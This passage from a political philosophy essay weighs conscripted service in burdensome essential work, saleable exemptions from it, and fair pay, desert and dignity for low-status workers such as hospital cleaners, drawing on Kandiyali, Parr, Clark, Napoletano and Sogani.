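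The ban also fits oddly with the rest of Kandiyali's proposal, which lets people do burdensome work full time if they choose. Anne may clean for 46 weeks a year as her own job, and nobody will stop her in order to protect her status. But she may not clean for two weeks in Ted's place. The ban therefore mainly prevents Ted from escaping the work, and its best defence is that everyone should do some of it, so that nobody can regard it as a job for other people.

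That defence is stronger against rich buyers than against Ted, who has cheap tastes and gives up income to avoid work. Few buyers would be like him. Most would be like the lawyer, who can earn $8,000 in two weeks and pay the cook $1,600 to serve for her. If nearly everyone with a good salary did this, the service would become another job for the poor, and people would no longer share the experience as Kandiyali wants.

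However, the ban means fewer meals when the lawyer would have donated. If she serves her 80 hours at the soup kitchen, she cooks 3,200 meals. If the cook takes her place, he makes 2,400, and the $6,400 she has left buys another 9,600. This is a reason to consider something milder than a ban, but not to let every lawyer buy an exemption, since few would give the money away. The state could let people sell half their service and make them do the other half in person. It could also charge a large fee for exemptions and spend it on cleaners' wages.

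On current evidence, harm to Anne's status does not justify forbidding the trade, because the harm is speculative and a ban would certainly cost her $500. A trial in a few towns could show whether people who serve treat cleaners better afterwards, and whether that improvement disappears when their neighbours can pay to avoid serving. If both were true, the case for a ban would be much stronger.

### Paying for the burden

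Tom Parr, a political theorist who has pressed the objection about Ted and Anne, argues in *In cash we trust?* (2022) that the main problem with many miserable jobs is that workers do not get a fair wage for the burdens they bear. He defends the "evaporation thesis", which holds that workers' claims on the government for particular protections at work disappear as their earnings rise. For instance, someone who earns $200,000 a year for dull work on an oil rig has a weaker claim to government protection from boredom than Hopps has. Parr accepts that there are limits to what cash can make up for.

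In *Justice in the Labor Market* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues more broadly that labour policy should, within limits, aim to give people equal bargaining power. If people judge that this would cost too much, the government should protect them against the particular disadvantages of having less power. Workers could then bargain for whatever they value, such as higher pay, regular hours or more creative work.

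This would help to fix the problem Mill saw in Smith's theory of wages. If a man who cleans drains for $12 an hour could also get an $18 warehouse job, his employer would have to pay him $23 to put up with the smell, and nobody would have to force lawyers to share the work.

Parr and Kandiyali disagree about whose judgement should count. Kandiyali relies on what he calls mild perfectionism, the view that some things, such as health, esteem and the chance to develop one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. Baku Research Institute's *Why must the poor do the worst jobs?* also uses perfectionism to argue that all citizens should share bad but necessary work. Parr thinks governments should avoid controversial claims about what makes work valuable and defer to workers' preferences. If Hopps would rather have $5 more an hour than a chance to take X-rays, Parr would give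 that preference great weight. Deferring to her seems more respectful, and she surely knows her own life better than a philosopher does. But preferences can adapt to bad options, as Kandiyali says of Anne, so a government that asks people what they want should also make sure they have seen some alternatives.

In "Must Everyone Do Essential Work?", a chapter of her Oxford thesis *Divisions of labour* (2026), Rebecca Clark argues that it could in theory be fair to let the market decide who does essential work, but not how much they are compensated. On this view, Anne may do the cleaning while Ted avoids it, but being paid the going rate doesn't mean she is paid enough. The two decisions are hard to separate in practice because pay affects who wants the work. If the state tops up Hopps's pay from $14.60 to $25, more people will want her job, and the hospital may respond by cutting its share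 of the wage. A legal minimum would prevent that, though the hospital might then hire fewer cleaners.

Clark also argues that a state may tax the income of people in "sin" industries at a higher rate, because they violate a duty to contribute to society. If Clark is right, someone who takes a harmful job in order to donate owes society something before she gives any money away, and her taxes should reflect it.

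Napoletano (2025), in *Desert or dignity?*, doubts that anybody can deserve a wage, which challenges the common view that Hopps deserves more. A wage is one side of an exchange, he argues, so if workers can deserve what they get, then so can everyone else who buys or sells. Yet we don't usually say that a customer who has paid for a packet of seeds deserves the seeds. If the shop keeps his money and gives him nothing, the shop has cheated him, and it seems odd to add that not getting what he deserved is a second injustice. Napoletano also imagines a rich man who buys absurdly overpriced seeds when there are cheaper shops nearby, because he doesn't care what he spends. The price is out of proportion, but it is hard to see an injustice.

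These examples are not decisive. Many people say that coffee growers deserve a better price for their beans because they are poor and have few other buyers. The man with the seeds could have gone next door, so the difference between him and Hopps may lie in their bargaining positions rather than in whether wages can be deserved.

Napoletano thinks dignity explains why some wages are unjust better than desert does. If a hospital pays one cleaner less than another for equally good work, we can object that it treats her as a lesser person, without calculating what either deserves. King's complaint about starvation wages can be defended in the same way. Dignity is less helpful in setting a figure, since it is hard to say whether $14.60 is an insult and $18 is not. Napoletano does not claim to have a general theory of the just wage. His view is also compatible with Kandiyali's point about appreciation,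 because Hopps can deserve esteem for her work even if nobody can deserve a wage.

Higher pay may not be enough to make colleagues treat Hopps as an equal. Sogani (2025), in *Work, Social Status & Self-Esteem*, considers when managers may adopt policies that rank their staff by status, such as a lawn that only professors may walk on. Managers might argue that high status gives people something to work for, helps supervisors keep their authority, rewards people who have earned it by contributing more, or makes up for the other burdens of a job. Sogani finds that each reason justifies less than it seems to. The last is especially awkward for hospitals, because it implies that Hopps should have higher status than the surgeons.

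Some differences in treatment are harmless. Sogani discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who compares letting a doctor on duty through traffic with letting a lord's carriage through. Everyone benefits if the doctor arrives quickly, but the lord goes first only because people think his time matters more than theirs. A hospital could review its rules in the same way. It has a good reason to give surgeons priority for the lift in an emergency, but not to give them a better canteen, which it could open to the cleaners without conscripting anyone.
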